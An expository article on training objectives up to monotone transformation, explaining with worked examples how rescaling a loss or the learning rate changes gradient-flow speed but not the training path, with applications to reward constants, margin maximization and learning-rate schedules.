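# Training objectives up to monotone transformation and time reparameterization

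## Losses, gradients and training paths

In machine learning, a loss function, commonly called the training objective, assigns a number to every possible setting of a model, and training searches for settings where that number is low. The usual procedures follow the loss downhill in small steps. In the idealized case of infinitely small steps, replacing the loss with an increasing function of it, such as the cube of a positive loss, changes only the speed of travel. From the same start, the model still follows the same path to the same end.

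Decision theorists have long worked with a similar freedom in choosing numbers. Expected-utility theory uses numbers to represent an agent's preferences among gambles, and many sets of numbers fit the same preferences. Any two sets differ only in zero point and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Comparing utilities with training objectives requires a few terms, mostly from calculus.

### Parameters, loss and gradient

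A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A small language model has about a hundred million. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large language models, reports 1.6 trillion parameters for the larger of its two models, of which 49 billion are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). A complete setting of the parameters is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and training moves that point.

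The loss L is a function of the parameters. It is usually a sum of errors, one for each training example, where each error depends on the parameters only through the model's output (Chen and Muñoz Ewald, 2024, *Gradient Flow in Parameter Space Is Equivalent to Linear Interpolation*). For language models the standard error is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Nothing from Something* (2026), a study of whether a language model can discover the number zero, uses cross-entropy as the training objective for models with 124 million parameters. One of these models had a training loss of 2.99 after 98,000 training steps on ordinary web text. If the logarithm is natural, that corresponds to a typical probability of exp(−2.99), or about one in twenty, for the correct next token.

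The gradient of L, written ∇L, lists the rate at which L changes when each parameter increases and the others stay fixed. As a vector in parameter space, the gradient points in the direction in which L rises fastest, and its length is the rate of rise in that direction.

A loss with two parameters, x and y, is enough to show most of what matters about paths:

L = (x² + 4y²)/2

The loss x²/2 + 2y² has its lowest value, 0, at (0, 0), and its gradient is (x, 4y). At (1, 1) the loss is 2.5 and the gradient is (1, 4), so the loss is four times as steep in the y direction as in the x direction.

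Gradient descent repeats one operation: compute the gradient at the current point and take a step the opposite way. If θ stands for all the parameters together, the rule is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ)

where η, the learning rate, is a positive number that sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1, the first step from (1, 1) leads to (0.9, 0.6) and lowers the loss from 2.5 to 1.125. The second leads to (0.81, 0.36).

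Large training runs are more complicated, partly because engineers change the learning rate as they go. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a later model from the same developer, describes a learning rate that rises to 0.00026 over the first 2,000 steps and stays there until the model has processed 28 trillion tokens. It then falls to a tenth of that value by 40 trillion tokens and remains there until the run ends at 45 trillion. Instead of the plain rule above, the developers used Muon and AdamW, two procedures that reshape the gradient before each step. Plain gradient descent is therefore a simplification, though most of the theory rests on it.

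### From steps to a flow

Gradient flow simplifies further by removing the steps. The derivation in RBC Borealis' *Gradient flow*, a tutorial, takes two lines. Move θₖ to the left-hand side of the rule and divide by the learning rate, which gives (θₖ₊₁ − θₖ)/η = −∇L(θₖ). Then let η go to zero. The left-hand side becomes a rate of change, and the result is a differential equation:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

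The parameters now move continuously, with velocity equal to minus the gradient. The variable t is the limit of the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, not the computing time. Ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and a hundred steps at 0.01 both correspond to one unit of t.

For the quadratic example the equation splits into two, dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = −4y. A quantity that shrinks at a rate proportional to itself decays exponentially, so from a starting point (x₀, y₀) the solution is

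x = x₀·exp(−t), y = y₀·exp(−4t)

Gradient descent on the same loss multiplies x by (1 − η) and y by (1 − 4η) at every step. Starting from (1, 1) and going as far as t = 1, it gives these values:

| Learning rate | Steps | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.3487 | 0.0060 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.3660 | 0.0169 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.3677 | 0.0182 |
| Gradient flow | none | 0.3679 | 0.0183 |

Each tenfold cut in the learning rate shrinks the remaining gap between gradient descent and gradient flow by a factor of roughly ten. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) gives a general bound of this kind for least squares, which fits a linear formula by minimizing squared errors. For a fixed amount of flow time and a small enough learning rate, this gap is at most a constant times the learning rate.

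*Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (Elkabetz and Cohen, 2021) proves that, for any smooth loss, gradient descent stays within any chosen tolerance of gradient flow over any finite time if the learning rate is small enough. The learning rate needed depends on how the loss curves. If the loss curves upward in every direction by at least some fixed amount, as the quadratic does, one learning rate can work for a run of any length. If it curves downward in some directions, as neural network losses can, neighbouring paths can separate, and in the worst case the permitted learning rate shrinks exponentially as the time covered increases.

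Elkabetz and Cohen argue that this worst case, which would make gradient flow nearly useless as a model of training, is not typical. They show that for a common class of deep networks initialized near zero, the loss curves downward much less along the flow than at arbitrary points in parameter space. In their experiments on simple networks, reducing the learning rate often changed the training path only slightly. These results are reasonable support for using gradient flow to think about gradient descent, though Elkabetz and Cohen call the general relation between the two an open question. The results are weak evidence about a run like DeepSeek's, which uses a different learning rule and vastly more parameters.

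### Paths and timed trajectories

The solution of the quadratic example contains two kinds of information: where the parameters go, and when they get there. To keep only the first, eliminate t. The equation for x gives exp(−t) = x/x₀, provided x₀ is not zero. Since exp(−4t) is the fourth power of exp(−t),

y = y₀·(x/x₀)⁴

This curve, followed from (x₀, y₀) towards (0, 0), is the path, meaning the ordered set of points the run passes through, regardless of when it reaches them. The timed trajectory is the path together with the time of arrival at each point. For example, the path from (1, 1) passes through (0.5, 0.0625), and the timed trajectory also includes the arrival time there, t = ln 2, or about 0.69.

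Terminology varies. MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes *First Order Autonomous ODE Systems and First Order ODE's* use "trajectory" for the curve a point traces, without its speed. When the notes eliminate time, they also drop the arrowhead that marks direction. A training path must include direction, because a run that climbed the loss from near (0, 0) to (1, 1) could pass through the same points as one that descended it the opposite way.

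A time change, or time reparameterization, relabels the times along a path while preserving their order. *(Non)Invariance of dynamical quantities for orbit equivalent flows* (2010) defines two flows as time reparameterizations of each other if they trace the same curve in the same direction from every starting point. The ratio of their speeds may vary from place to place.

Chen and Muñoz Ewald study a modified gradient flow in which, under a condition on the network's derivatives, the outputs approach the correct answers exponentially but never reach them. Reparameterizing time turns this into straight-line motion at constant speed, with arrival at time 1. For the quadratic, the same substitution, s = 1 − exp(−t), gives x = x₀(1 − s) and y = y₀(1 − s)⁴. The infinite range of t now corresponds to s between 0 and 1, and the trajectory reaches (0.5, 0.0625) at s = 0.5. The timing has changed,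 but eliminating s gives the same curve as before, y = y₀·(x/x₀)⁴.

### Level sets, critical points and basins

A level set is the set of parameter values at which the loss has one given value, like a contour line on a map. In the example, the level sets are ellipses around (0, 0), and the one for L = 2 passes through (2, 0) and (0, 1). The loss does not change along a level set, so the gradient, wherever it is not zero, meets the level set at a right angle. The path does too, which is why it curves. At (1, 1), the straight route to the minimum would lower x and y equally, but the flow lowers y four times as fast as x.

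A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero. Gradient flow that starts there stays there. The quadratic's only critical point is its minimum at (0, 0), but a critical point need not be a minimum. For example, a model might multiply its input by one parameter, w₁, and then by another, w₂, when the correct overall factor is 1. A natural loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. Every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum, while (0, 0) is a saddle, because moving away from it at first lowers the loss along the line w₁ = w₂ and raises it along the line w₁ = −w₂.

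This toy model is the smallest example of a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several matrices in turn. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) reports a proof that in such networks each trajectory of gradient flow converges to a critical point. That point can be a saddle. In the toy model, the flow from w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5 moves straight toward the saddle at (0, 0), but almost any small change to the starting point would send it to a minimum instead.

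The basin of a minimum is the set of starting points from which gradient flow converges to it, possibly only in the limit of infinite time. For the quadratic, the basin is the whole plane. The one-parameter loss (x² − 1)² has minima at 1 and −1, whose basins are the positive and negative numbers respectively. Zero is a critical point between them and belongs to neither basin.

Bégout, Bolte and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Gradient Extremals, Talwegs, Valleys, and Directional Alignment for Generic Gradient Descent* that a single quadratic is a fairly good guide to the final approach to a minimum. They prove that if the loss curves upward by a different amount along each principal direction at a minimum, almost every path near it ends up aligned with the direction of least curvature. On each nearby level set, the slope is gentlest close to that direction. The line through these gentlest points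 is the "talweg", a term from topography for the path along a valley floor.

In the example, the curvatures are 1 and 4, and the talweg is the x-axis. The path y = y₀·(x/x₀)⁴ becomes tangent to this axis as it approaches the minimum. Assuming that the loss curves upward in every direction excludes minima like those of the two-factor model, where the loss is flat along the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The quadratic is therefore a good guide near isolated minima, but not near minima that form a continuous curve or surface.

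### Equivalence classes and invariants

An equivalence class is the set of all functions that count as the same under a stated set of transformations. If the only permitted transformation is adding a constant, the class of L = (x² + 4y²)/2 contains every function of the form L + b, such as L + 7. An invariant is a property that every member of the class shares. The location of the minimum and the difference in loss between any two points are invariants of this class. The lowest value of the loss is not, since it is 0 for L and 7 for L + 7. Permitting more transformations makes the class larger, which can remove invariants but cannot add any.

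The choice of transformations therefore needs care, for flows as well. The theory of differential equations commonly uses topological equivalence. *Equivalence of dynamical systems*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, calls two flows topologically equivalent if a continuous, reversible deformation of space carries the curves of one onto the curves of the other and keeps the direction of time. In this sense, the flow of (x² + 4y²)/2 is equivalent to the flow of (x² + y²)/2, whose paths are straight lines into the origin. Replacing |y| by its fourth root, while keeping the sign of y, straightens the curves of the first flow.

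Allowing deformations of parameter space is too permissive for training, because each point is a model with particular behaviour and a deformation would exchange one model for another. For training, two losses should count as equivalent if they move the parameters along the same path from every starting point, differing only in speed.

(x² + 4y²)/2 is one of many functions that meet this standard. Doubling it doubles every velocity but leaves the path y = y₀·(x/x₀)⁴ unchanged. Other increasing transformations also preserve the path. Yet the training program computes one particular function, and when researchers name a training objective, as *Nothing from Something* does with cross-entropy, they name that function and report its values. The claim that one model has a lower loss than another depends only on the order of those values, while the claim that the first half of a run achieved most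 of the improvement depends on their sizes. If many functions produce the same path, in what sense does training have one of them as its objective?

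## Why an increasing transformation of the loss keeps the path

An increasing transformation of a loss changes the values assigned to its level sets but keeps the level sets in the same order. Gradient flow crosses each level set at a right angle, towards lower values, so its direction at every point stays the same and only its speed can change. This follows from the chain rule, which also gives the exact change in speed.

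### The proof

Take a function f whose derivative f′ is positive at every value of L, and train on f(L) instead of L. When one parameter increases slightly, f(L) changes f′(L) times as fast as L does. The factor is the same for every parameter, so it multiplies the whole gradient:

∇f(L) = f′(L)·∇L

Gradient flow on the new loss is therefore

dθ/dt = −f′(L)·∇L

Now time the same run with a second clock, s, that starts at zero and runs at the rate ds/dt = f′(L). Because f′(L) is positive, s always increases, and it puts the points of the run in the same order as t does. The velocity per unit of s is the velocity per unit of t divided by f′(L):

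dθ/ds = (dθ/dt)/(ds/dt) = −∇L

This is gradient flow on L, with s as its time. The runs on f(L) and L start at the same point, and only one solution leaves each point as long as the gradient of L is locally Lipschitz, which roughly means that it does not change too abruptly. The two runs therefore pass through the same points in the same order. At time t, the run on f(L) is where the run on L was at time s(t).

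The simplest case is multiplication by a positive constant a, where f′(L) = a and s = at. *When Does Learning Renormalize?* (2025) proves this case by substituting θ(at) into the equation for the rescaled loss. *Self-contracted curves are gradient flows of convex functions* (Durand-Cartagena and Lemenant, 2018) proves a more general version, in which any positive, continuous function of time multiplies the gradient over a finite period, whether or not that function comes from a transformation of the loss.

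The argument also applies beyond plain gradient flow, because it uses only the fact that the transformation multiplies the velocity by a positive number. *Optimization by Reparametrization* (2026) rescales time in the same way for mirror flow, in which a matrix that depends on the current parameters multiplies the gradient.

For the quadratic L = (x² + 4y²)/2, squaring the loss gives f′(L) = 2L = x² + 4y², and the flow becomes

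dx/dt = −(x² + 4y²)·x, dy/dt = −4(x² + 4y²)·y

Dividing the second equation by the first cancels the bracket and leaves dy/dx = 4y/x. The solution through (x₀, y₀) is y = y₀·(x/x₀)⁴, the same curve as before. The bracket is the factor by which the speed changes at each point. It equals 5 at (1, 1) and about 0.27 at (0.5, 0.0625), so a run on L² starts five times as fast as a run on L but later falls behind. It reaches (0.5, 0.0625) at about t = 1.07, while the run on L reaches it at t = 0.69.

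### Four arrival times

A change of clock can turn an infinite wait into a finite one. Suppose that L = r²/2, where r is the distance from the minimum. Every path is then a straight line to the minimum, and r alone describes a run's progress. Starting from r = 1, four versions of the loss give these results:

| Loss | Velocity, dr/dt | Position at time t | Time to reach r = 0.1 | Arrival at r = 0 |
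|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | −r | exp(−t) | 2.30 | never |
| √(2L) | −1 | 1 − t | 0.90 | t = 1 |
| log L | −2/r | √(1 − 4t) | 0.2475 | t = 1/4 |
| L² | −r³ | 1/√(1 + 2t) | 49.5 | never |

The run on L approaches the minimum exponentially, but the run on L² approaches it only as a power of t. On L², each tenfold reduction in r takes about a hundred times as long as the one before.

The arrival times follow from dt = ds/f′(L). The total time for a run on f(L) is the integral of 1/f′(L) over the whole run on L, from s = 0 to infinity. Along the run on L, L = exp(−2s)/2. For √(2L) the integrand is exp(−s), which integrates to 1. For log L it is exp(−2s)/2, which integrates to 1/4. For L² it is exp(2s), which grows without limit, so the integral diverges.

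*Accelerating Rescaled Gradient Descent* (2019) studies the losses |x|ᵖ/p with p above 2, which include L² as the case p = 4. Under gradient flow, these losses decrease only as a power of time, t⁻² when p = 4. Dividing the gradient by a suitable power of its length (2/3 when p = 4) changes the equation to dx/dt = −x, so x again approaches the minimum exponentially.

The same operation can make a flow that approaches the minimum exponentially reach it in finite time. On L = r²/2, if the gradient is divided by its length to the power α, with 0 < α ≤ 1, the flow arrives at t = 1/α. *On The Convergence of Euler Discretization of Finite-Time Convergent Gradient Flows* (2020) reports finite arrival times under this kind of rescaling for every loss that, like the quadratic, curves upward in all directions by at least some fixed amount.

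### Where the derivative is zero or infinite

An increasing function can have a derivative of zero at some point, and the proof then fails. For example, f(L) = (L − 1)³ is strictly increasing, so it ranks all parameter settings exactly as L does, but its derivative, 3(L − 1)², is zero at L = 1. Every point where L = 1 therefore becomes a critical point of the new loss, even if the gradient of L is nonzero there.

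On the quadratic, a run from (1, 1) starts at L = 2.5. Under (L − 1)³ it follows the usual curve but slows down as L falls towards 1, and it never gets past about (0.86, 0.56), where the curve meets the level set L = 1. However long the run continues, the time s on the second clock never exceeds about 0.15. A run that starts with L below 1 does not get stuck, because f′ is positive at every value of L along its path. The condition on f′ therefore only has to hold for the values of L between the start and the end of a run. A zero at the minimum value itself, as with L², slows the final approach, but the run still covers the whole path.

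An infinite derivative partway down is less of a problem. For example, the cube root of L − 1 is increasing, and its derivative is infinite at L = 1. The flow speeds up without limit as it nears that level set and crosses it in finite time. The velocity is undefined at the crossing, but the segments before and after it meet at the same point and together cover the original path.

The derivatives of √(2L) and log L with respect to L become infinite at the minimum, which is why those runs reach it in finite time. A second lemma by Durand-Cartagena and Lemenant covers a factor that goes to infinity at a finite time. If the factor's integral up to that time is also infinite, the run reaches, at that time, a critical point that the original flow only approaches. The integral is infinite in both cases here, since the factors are 1/(1 − t) and 2/(1 − 4t).

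The equation no longer defines the motion once a solution reaches the minimum, because √(2L) = r has a sharp point and no gradient there, and log L is undefined. Murray, Swenson and Kar (2017), in *Revisiting Normalized Gradient Descent*, face the same problem with a constant-speed flow. They treat a solution as ending when it reaches a critical point. They also describe a broader definition, due to Filippov, under which a solution that reaches a minimum stays there if the loss curves upward in every direction. At a saddle, a Filippov solution may stay indefinitely or leave, so the starting point no longer determines the rest of the path.

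Some common network designs produce losses with kinks, where the gradient does not exist even before any transformation. Part of the result still holds for these losses. *Curves of Descent* (2012) replaces gradient flow with curves that descend at nearly the steepest possible rate, and finds that such a curve for a loss is also one for a suitable increasing function of it, after a change of time. *The complexity of first-order optimization methods from a metric perspective* (2023) uses a version of the chain rule that needs distances between points but no gradients, in which the slope of φ(g) at a point is φ′(g) times the slope of g.

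### Any positive factor on the gradient

With f(L), the factor on the gradient depends only on the current loss. The proof works equally well for a factor that depends on the position, the time or the history of the run. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, states this as a "transfer theorem" and uses it in comparing learning rules. Singh writes the flow as

dθ/dt = −∇L/a(t)

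where a(t) is positive and 1/a(t) has a finite integral over any finite period. The new clock is the integral of 1/a(t), and on this clock the run is a gradient-flow run on L. If the integral grows to infinity as t does, the run covers the whole path and converges to the same limit whenever gradient flow has one. If the integral stays finite, the run covers only an initial segment.

The work is a single-author preprint from August 2026, but that is little reason to doubt this theorem, because its proof is the chain-rule argument above with weaker assumptions about the factor. When the transformed loss is f(L), 1/a(t) is f′(L). The stalled run under (L − 1)³ is an example of a finite total.

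A learning-rate schedule is another example, in the limit of small steps. If the learning rate falls like exp(−t), the total rescaled time is 1, so a run on the quadratic from (1, 1) converges to about (0.368, 0.018), the point ordinary gradient flow reaches at t = 1. If the learning rate falls like 1/(1 + t), which also goes to zero but more slowly, the total rescaled time is infinite and the run converges to the minimum.

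Singh concludes that any result about gradient flow carries over to the rescaled flow if it depends only on the path or its limit, while results about convergence rates do not. This holds for the idealized flow. With finite steps, changing the speed also changes the length of each step, which can make a run leave the path.

### Unit-speed flow

Since so many timed trajectories share a path, it helps to have a standard one. The natural choice is to divide the gradient by its own length:

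dθ/dt = −∇L/‖∇L‖

The parameters then move at speed 1, so the time since the start equals the distance travelled. Murray and colleagues prove that this flow visits the same points as gradient flow from the same start. They do this by relabelling each point of the gradient-flow run with the distance covered so far. Replacing L with f(L) multiplies both the gradient and its length by f′(L), so the factor cancels. Every permitted transformation of a loss therefore has the same unit-speed flow, with the same timing.

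On the quadratic, the unit-speed run from (1, 1) reaches the minimum at about t = 1.60, which is the length of the curve. The straight-line distance is 1.41.

An increasing transformation f of the loss can change the flow's speed only by a factor that is constant on each level set, so a unit-speed flow need not be the gradient flow of any transformed loss. For L = r²/2 it is, because √(2L) has a gradient of length 1 everywhere except at the minimum. For L = (x² + 4y²)/2, the gradient has length 2 at (2, 0) and length 4 at (0, 1). Both points lie on the level set L = 2, so the transformation multiplies both lengths by f′(2) and cannot make both equal to 1.

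Unit speed also has a drawback in some proofs. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) studies networks trained from very small initial parameters. As the initial size goes to zero, with time rescaled to match, training becomes a series of waits and sudden jumps. Parameterizing the path by distance alone omits the waits, while using ordinary time omits the route taken during each jump. The proof instead uses elapsed time plus distance travelled, which keeps the speed at or below 1 and preserves both the waits and the routes.

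Optimization theory has long used increasing transformations to bound the length of paths. Suppose the lowest loss is 0 and, for some increasing function φ, φ(L) has a slope of at least 1 throughout a region, except at the minimum. Then each unit of distance along the path lowers φ(L) by at least 1, so the path can be no longer than the total fall in φ(L). *Curves of Descent* proves finite length this way, using the fact that the transformed loss has the same descent curves as the original. For the quadratic, φ(L) = √(2L) works. Its value at the starting point (1, 1) is √5, so the path is at most 2.24 long. The actual length is 1.60.

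A loss has the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property if a suitable φ exists for it. *From error bounds to the complexity of first-order descent methods* (2015) explains this property as meaning that a function can be made sharp by relabelling its values.

### Constants added to the loss

Adding a constant b to the loss L changes neither the path nor the time at which gradient flow reaches each point on it, because the derivative of L + b with respect to L is 1. Gradient descent with finite steps is also unchanged, because L + b has the same gradients as L.

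Language models provide a standard example. Suppose that exactly two words can follow a certain phrase, with equal probability, and that a model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Its expected cross-entropy is 0.916 in natural logarithms. Of this, 0.693 is the entropy of the data, a measure of how unpredictable the next word really is, and no model can avoid it. The other 0.223 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they agree. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) proves the same decomposition for language models in general:

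expected cross-entropy = average KL divergence + entropy of the data

Cross-entropy and KL divergence differ only by the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model's parameters, so their gradients are identical. Training on one is therefore the same as training on the other, although only the KL divergence would be zero for a perfect model.

The unavoidable share of a model's loss is usually unknown. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that it can't be determined from the model's cross-entropy on a given word without asking humans. The training loss of 2.99 in *Nothing from Something* is therefore the sum of an unavoidable part and an avoidable part in unknown proportion, but training the model did not require knowing that proportion.

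Adding a constant to a loss can make it practical to estimate. Flow matching trains a network to give the velocity at each point that carries random noise towards realistic data such as images. The correct velocity is an average over all the data and is impractical to compute, as is the network's squared error against it. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022) instead compares the network with the velocity for one sampled data point at a time, which gives a loss that is easy to estimate from samples. This loss is larger because the velocities for single data points vary around their average, but that variation does not depend on the network's parameters, so the two losses differ only by a constant.

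### Constants added to every reward

In reinforcement learning, a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses actions, earns a reward at each step of an episode. Training maximizes the expected total reward J, so the loss is −J. Adding a constant c to every step's reward looks like adding a constant to the loss. But an episode of N steps collects the constant N times, and the expected total becomes

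J + c·E[N]

where E[N] is the expected length of an episode. If all episodes have the same length, the extra term is a constant and changes nothing. If the policy affects the length, the extra term has a gradient of its own, and the new loss is in general not a function of the old one.

If an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal, then J = −E[N], where N is the episode length, and training shortens the episodes. Adding 1 to every reward makes them all zero, so the gradient vanishes. Adding 2 instead gives +E[N], whose gradient is the negative of the original, so training teaches the agent to avoid the goal.

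*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes two tasks that isolate this effect. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or end the episode early by moving to a third. Every reward is +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. The rewards differ only by a constant per step, but the best policy is to keep alternating in the first task and to end the episode early in the second.

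Experiments show the effect in more complicated tasks. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tests a method that rewards an agent for behaving like a demonstrator. In every environment tested, the agent failed to learn the task when rewards were always positive, and its episodes always ran to the time limit. Always-negative rewards worked well when success was the only way to end an episode early. When episodes could also end early in other ways, always-negative rewards led to shorter episodes and a lower success rate than rewards that could take either sign.

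The constant is easy to overlook when the rewards are learned. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines the common practice of fitting a reward function to people's choices between pairs of short behaviour segments. The usual model predicts each choice from the difference between the segments' total rewards. If the segments have equal length, a constant added to the reward at every step cancels out, so no amount of data can determine it. Knox and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards can favour the wrong policies when episodes vary in length.

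*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes how to remove this freedom by treating a finished episode as continuing forever in a final state, with zero reward at each step. It also suggests that the problem may partly explain why researchers often force all episodes to have the same length.

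## What a change of speed alters

Take a loss with one parameter, L = exp(−w), which falls towards zero as w grows and has no minimum. Gradient flow on L obeys dw/dt = exp(−w), so a run from w = 0 follows w = log(1 + t). Flow on log L, which equals −w, moves at constant speed and gives w = t. Both runs pass through every positive number in increasing order, but on very different timetables:

| | Flow on L | Flow on log L |
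|---|---|---|
| Position at time t | log(1 + t) | t |
| Position at t = 1,000 | 6.9 | 1,000 |
| Value of L at time t | 1/(1 + t) | exp(−t) |
| Time to reach w = 20 | 485 million | 20 |

The choice between training on L and training on log L affects the rate of convergence, the model at the end of a fixed budget, and the shape of the loss curve. On a logarithmic scale, the loss curve from training on log L is a straight line, while the curve from training on L flattens out as though training had nearly stalled.

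A stopping rule that depends only on the path picks the same model in both runs. Stopping when L reaches 0.01 gives w = 4.6 in both, whereas stopping at t = 10 gives w = 2.4 in one run and w = 10 in the other. A plot of test error against training loss is also the same for both runs. The same model has the lowest test error in each, provided both runs reach it.

### Convergence to the largest margin

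The same contrast appears in a standard classification problem. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of an input's features and uses its sign to choose between two classes. Data are linearly separable if some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly, and the margin is the distance from the classifier's boundary to the nearest example. The exponential loss averages exp(−z) over the examples, where z is the weighted sum, with its sign reversed for examples of the negative class. Once the weights separate the data, scaling them up lowers every term, so they grow without limit and only their direction can converge.

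According to *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), the direction of the weights converges slowly to the one with the largest margin. The remaining error in direction shrinks as 1/log t, while the loss falls as 1/t. A run may therefore have to continue until its loss is exponentially small to get close to the largest margin.

A dataset of three examples from Wang, Min and Wu (2023), in *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling*, makes the cause visible. If the largest margin is 0.6, the loss is

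L = exp(−0.6w₁)·[2exp(−0.8w₂) + exp(0.8w₂)]/3

The best direction is along the w₁ axis. The first factor keeps w₁ increasing forever, as in the one-parameter example, while the bracket moves w₂ towards about 0.433. Late in a run, the angle between the weights and the best direction is therefore about 0.433/w₁ radians. This relation is a property of the path, so it holds for flow on both L and log L.

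The speed at which w₁ grows depends on how time is parameterized. Starting from (0, 0), flow on log L gives w₁ = 0.6t, and flow on L gives approximately w₁ = log(1 + 0.34t)/0.6. At t = 1,000, flow on log L has reached w₁ = 600 and is 0.04 degrees from the best direction, while flow on L has reached w₁ = 9.7 and is 2.6 degrees away. Flow on L would not reach w₁ = 600 until after t = 10¹⁵⁶.

Gradient descent can follow the faster time scale by dividing the step size by the current loss at each step. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* that this is the same as using a constant step size on a transformed loss, which is log L for the exponential loss.

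Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, derive the slow and fast rates from a single bound. For n examples, the error in the direction is at most a constant times

log n / Σ ηⱼLⱼ

where ηⱼ is the learning rate at step j and Lⱼ is the loss before that step. Each product ηⱼLⱼ is the time that the step takes on the clock of log L. If the learning rate is 1/Lⱼ, every product is 1 and the sum is t. If the learning rate is constant, the loss falls roughly as 1/j and the sum grows only as log t. Ji and Telgarsky also construct data on which neither rate can be improved.

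Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) obtained the first result of this kind in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They divided each step by the loss but also shrank the steps as 1/√t. Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky (2021), in *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration*, later added momentum, which carries earlier gradients into each step. Wang and colleagues instead interrupted the loss-scaled steps from time to time to lengthen the weight vector.

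| Method, for exponential loss | Bound on the gap to the largest margin after t steps | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate | 1/log t | *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* |
| Loss-scaled steps, shrinking as 1/√t | log t/√t | Nacson and colleagues |
| Loss-scaled steps | 1/t | Ji and Telgarsky |
| Loss-scaled steps with momentum | log t/t² | Ji and colleagues |
| Loss-scaled steps with lengthening of the weights | exponential in t | Wang and colleagues |

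In the limit of small steps, the first three methods differ only in speed. Momentum also changes the direction of each step. Lengthening the weights doesn't change the classifier's decisions or margin, but it moves training to a different path, where the gradient pulls harder towards the best direction. Wang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the data, the weights' direction converges no faster than 1/t without this lengthening, even with loss-scaled steps.

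The number of steps needed to reach a loss of ε also matches the one-parameter example. Zhang and colleagues list bounds proportional to 1/ε for small constant steps, up to logarithmic factors, and to log(1/ε) for small loss-scaled steps. These are the times at which 1/(1 + t) and exp(−t) fall to ε. They also prove that with much larger loss-scaled steps, the average of the weights over the run reaches any ε in about 1/γ² steps, where γ is the largest margin. The loss can rise during such a run, so gradient flow no longer describes it.

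The lower bound is more informative about how much computation training requires. On some datasets, no method in a broad family of gradient-only methods can separate the classes in fewer than about 1/γ² steps. Relabelling time cannot reduce this computation when it is measured in gradient evaluations.

Nacson and colleagues also tried dividing the gradient by its length in neural networks. After 3,000 steps on images of handwritten digits, a two-layer network had a test error of 1.4 percent, against 1.91 percent for ordinary gradient descent. After 7,800 steps on small colour photographs, a 28-layer network's errors were 6.93 percent with the scaled gradient and 9.90 percent without it. Scaling the gradient can therefore improve the model reached in a fixed number of steps. Because the steps were not infinitely small, the two runs may also have taken different paths, and the experiments do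 not separate that effect from the effect of speed.

### Summed learning rate as training time

As long as gradient flow describes training well, a learning-rate schedule changes only the speed of training, and two schedules whose learning rates add up to the same total produce the same model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained on its last 5 trillion tokens at a tenth of the peak learning rate. If every step processes the same number of tokens, this stretch adds as much to the total as half a trillion tokens at the peak rate, so gradient flow gives no reason to train on the other 4.5 trillion.

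Experiments with language models support summed learning rate as a first approximation. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, found that runs with equal sums tend to have similar final losses, though "a non-negligible discrepancy remains". They predict the loss with

L₀ + A·S^(−α) − D

where S is the summed learning rate, L₀, A and α are fitted constants, and D is an additional reduction that comes from lowering the learning rate. With a constant learning rate after warm-up, D is zero, and the power law in S fits well across model sizes, learning rates and lengths of run.

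The first version of D was proportional to how far the learning rate had fallen from its peak. It captured the rough size of the discrepancy, but it predicted an immediate drop in loss after a sudden cut in the learning rate, whereas the real loss declined smoothly. In the final version, each cut adds a term to D that grows with the learning rate summed since that cut, then levels off.

Luo and colleagues fitted the constants to at most three runs and could then predict loss curves for schedules outside the fit. They also searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss. The schedule they found keeps the learning rate constant for a while before lowering it. In a test with a 400-million-parameter model and 12 billion tokens, it beat the widely used cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls along a cosine curve. Tissue and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate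 Annealing*, had already found a formula with the same two parts, a power law in the area under the learning-rate curve and a correction for lowering the rate, and needed only one or two training curves to fit it.

A pure time change cannot lower the loss at a given sum, so the correction must come from something that gradient flow omits, most likely noise. Training estimates each gradient from a sample of the data, and the error moves the parameters at random. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) analyses this effect in a simplified regression problem, and *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the result to design schedules.

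In this theory, the expected loss has one part that depends only on the summed learning rate and another due to noise. A step with learning rate η adds noise in proportion to η². Later steps gradually remove that noise, and how much remains depends on the learning rate summed since it was added. Ten steps at 0.1 and a hundred steps at 0.01 have the same summed learning rate, but their squared rates add up to 0.1 and 0.01 respectively. Noise from the last steps has the least time to fade, which is a reason to make those steps small. But lowering the rate too early slows both learning and the removal of earlier noise.

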